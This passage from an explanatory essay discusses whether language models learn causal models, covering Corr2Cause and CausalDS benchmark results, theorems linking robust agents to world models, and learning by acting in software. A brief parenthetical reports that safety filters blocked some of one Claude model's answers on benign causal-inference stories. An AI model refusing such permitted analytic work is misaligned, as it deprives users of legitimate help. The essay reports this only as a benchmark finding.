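"A directly causes B" is therefore not a valid conclusion. If A is coffee and C is malaria, the first arrangement describes the region where B is wealth, and the third describes the region where B is altitude. But if A and C are independent until we know B, and then become correlated, both must cause B, so "A directly causes B" is a valid conclusion. Evidence consisting only of correlations can therefore sometimes establish causes, if we assume that nothing is hidden and that no independence is a coincidence.

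Jin and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 or earlier. They scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's "valid" verdicts that are right) and recall R (the share of valid conclusions that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best model had an F1 score of 33.38 out of 100, GPT-4 scored 29.08, and guessing scored 20.38. A model could beat guessing by calling every conclusion valid, as one version of GPT-3 did. Its recall was 100 per cent and its precision was 15.23 per cent, which gave it an F1 of 26.43, only 2.65 points below GPT-4.

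After training on about 200,000 such questions, the best model scored 94.74. Its score fell to 55.45 when the researchers reworded the proposed conclusions, and to 67.87 when they kept the wording but renamed the variables, starting from the end of the alphabet instead of the beginning. Renaming variables doesn't change what causes what, so the model must have learned much more about the phrasing of the questions than about causal inference.

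Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) later improved on this in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* by leading models through a standard procedure one question at a time. The procedure starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes the connection between any two that are independent (outright or once others are known), finds where two causes share an effect, and works out any other directions that follow. All five models they tried did better, and renaming the variables didn't undo the gain. However, the researchers supplied the method, and the models only had to carry it out. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that two models trained to reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than conventional models on the same questions, and attributes this to the steps in their written reasoning.

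### Invented problems for the models of 2026

The most recent evidence comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026). Its program draws a causal structure at random, generates data from it, and has a language model write a story that fits. In one of these stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The model being tested gets the story and the data, writes and runs its own analysis code without internet access, and answers questions from all three of Pearl's levels.

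Some questions can't be answered from the available information, and the correct response is to abstain. The survey of coffee and malaria would be such a case if altitude mattered and nobody had recorded it. A model that answered "18 per cent" would be confusing observation with intervention.

Leban and colleagues tested twelve models on an exam modelled on real datasets and on a harder one, three times each. These are some of the average scores on tasks that are simply right or wrong, including whether to abstain:

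| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

(Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam is low partly because safety filters blocked some answers. For the hard exam, the researchers left out stories that had triggered a refusal.)

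Every model could identify the causal structure in the story almost without error. The models differed in how well they judged whether that structure was enough to answer the question. Their most common reasoning mistake was to claim that the structure was enough when it wasn't. Some models answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

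This mistake usually involved a variable like the subsidy, which affects erosion only through irrigation. Economists call such a variable an instrument and often use one to estimate an effect when a common cause is hidden. But this requires a further assumption that the causal structure doesn't guarantee, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. So the models were often applying a sound method where its conditions didn't hold, a mistake that people also make.

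GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat causal facts from its corpus. The structures and data were new, and the researchers checked that the answers didn't depend on the familiar causes and effects that had inspired some of the stories. Astra must have applied general rules to cases that nobody had written about. It probably learned those rules from textbooks, as students do.

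Yet the test doesn't show that such models can discover causes, because the stories mention what affects what. In Corr2Cause, a model has to infer this from correlations. Astra was also weaker at judging how uncertain its estimates were. It came only fourth overall on the hard exam because the ranges it gave too often missed the true value. All the models had this weakness, and most of the ranges that missed were centred in the right place but too narrow.

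### What coping with change requires

These tests measure what particular models can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any system that continues to make good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned a causal model of those surroundings.

Suppose a clinic manager is deciding whether to stock extra malaria tests, which is worthwhile when more than 25 per cent of people in her district have malaria. She knows only that the district grows coffee. The expected rate is therefore 18 per cent, and she shouldn't order the tests. Then the government makes every district plant coffee. If altitude explains the correlation, the expected rate in her district is now 30 per cent, and she should order them. If coffee itself protects people, the rate is still 18 per cent, and she shouldn't. Her decision after the change therefore shows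 which of the two causal models fits her behaviour, even if she never talks about causes.

The proof extends this idea to an agent that makes the best decision after every change in a large family, including random mixtures of changes. Suppose we tell the manager that a lottery will assign her a high district with probability q and a low one otherwise. The expected malaria rate is then 50 − 40q per cent, which drops below 25 when q passes 0.625. If she stops ordering tests at that point, we learn something about the rates she is using. From enough of these switching points, we can reconstruct what causes what, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that affect how well the decisions turn out. The exceptions require very finely tuned probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes.

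The theorem also assumes that decisions don't affect the surroundings. This fits text prediction well, because a bare model's predictions don't change the corpus during training, just as ordering tests doesn't infect anyone. The requirement of good performance after every change is harder to meet. Training rewards a model for predicting one collection of text. That collection includes some changes, such as reports from before and after Burundi closed its border in 2024, but it covers very few of the changes the theorem requires. So a low training penalty doesn't show that a model would perform well after every change. Richens and Everitt add that an incentive to learn a causal model isn't enough, because a system can't learn one that its training data leave undetermined.

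For a text predictor, the relevant causal model would also have to include what makes people write what they write. Where malaria spreads influences articles about malaria, but so do the writers' beliefs. If everyone believed that coffee prevented malaria, a model that perfectly predicted what people would write after a change in farming policy might have to predict many mistaken articles.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. Their term "world model" means the probabilities of what happens next after each action in each situation. The agent must be able to pursue goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible and reachable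 from one another, and its rules must not change.

One can then work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose lorries sometimes get through a border post at the first attempt and sometimes don't. We give an agent a choice between two goals for its next 100 attempts, to get through more than 60 times or to get through at most 60 times. If it chooses the first, it is acting as if the chance of getting through were above roughly 60 per cent. By varying the 60, we can narrow the figure down. If P is the true probability, the error of the recovered value is at most

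√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, this comes to about 0.075 for goals with 101 steps, but about 0.75 for goals with two steps, which is too large to be useful. An agent that handles long tasks must therefore have learned fairly exactly how its environment behaves, while one that handles only short tasks may have learned very little. In an experiment with a small artificial environment of 20 states, the method still worked well on average with agents that failed completely at some goals.

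Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model. It can always choose the best action even if no one could recover the probabilities from its choices. A bare model has no goals to pursue, so the theorem gives no reason to think that it has a world model. A bare model does give the probability of each next token, so it has a model of how text continues, but the dispute about Burundi concerns the world that the text is about. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would not meet the theorem's condition either, because it so often failed after a detour.

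Even where the theorem applies, the agent's causal knowledge may be incomplete. Suppose two things always change in the same step, and an agent has learned how likely each combination is after each of its actions. It can plan for any goal with those probabilities, but it usually can't tell from them which of the two affects the other. It would need to know this only if the environment changed, for instance if someone else took control of one of them. So coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, and they don't draw conclusions about what the agent knows in the philosophical sense.

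### Learning by acting

Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models in software environments. The model issues a command, the computer runs it, and the output becomes part of the model's input. That input therefore includes the effects of the model's own interventions, which no corpus provides.

Engineers, for example, tend to restart a server when it's already failing, so restarts and crashes appear together in online forums, just as coffee and healthy people do in the survey. A model that learned only from this correlation might expect a restart to cause a crash. If it restarts a healthy server a few times, it will see that the server doesn't crash.

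Hidden common causes are also less likely when the model chooses the commands itself. An engineer may restart a machine because of a smell of burning plastic and never mention the smell in the forum. A model's choice of command depends only on its weights, the text in its input and a random draw, so everything in the environment that influenced the choice is recorded. Training can therefore, in principle, separate the effect of a command from the circumstances that prompted it.

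However, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model which commands lead to success, so the model may not learn to predict what a command would do when it is a bad choice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) criticises research on language-model agents for focusing almost entirely on choosing actions. Its remedy is to train language models to predict the next state of agents' environments, and it cites the theorem about general agents as a reason to do so.

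A model that can spend hours repairing a program is much closer to the agent in that theorem than a bare model is, because it pursues goals over many steps. The theorem's other assumptions fit less well, because a model sees only a small part of a large software system, and the system changes as people update it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds for agents that can't see everything. But a model would still have to succeed at a wide enough range of goals, and success at repairing programs is little evidence of success at other kinds of task.

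It's also unclear how much training by action contributed to the results on *CausalDS*, because the models differ in size, corpus and much else. Nobody has compared two models that differ only in whether they learned by acting.

A model learns mostly about software this way. It can find out that editing a map file changes what a program displays, but no command it runs will affect mosquitoes or hills. An agent that booked lorries from Kigali to Bujumbura through a freight company's website could learn more about the physical world, for example by sending some through Tanzania and seeing how much later they arrived. But it couldn't close the border, so it would have to learn what a closure does from people's reports, as Bob would.
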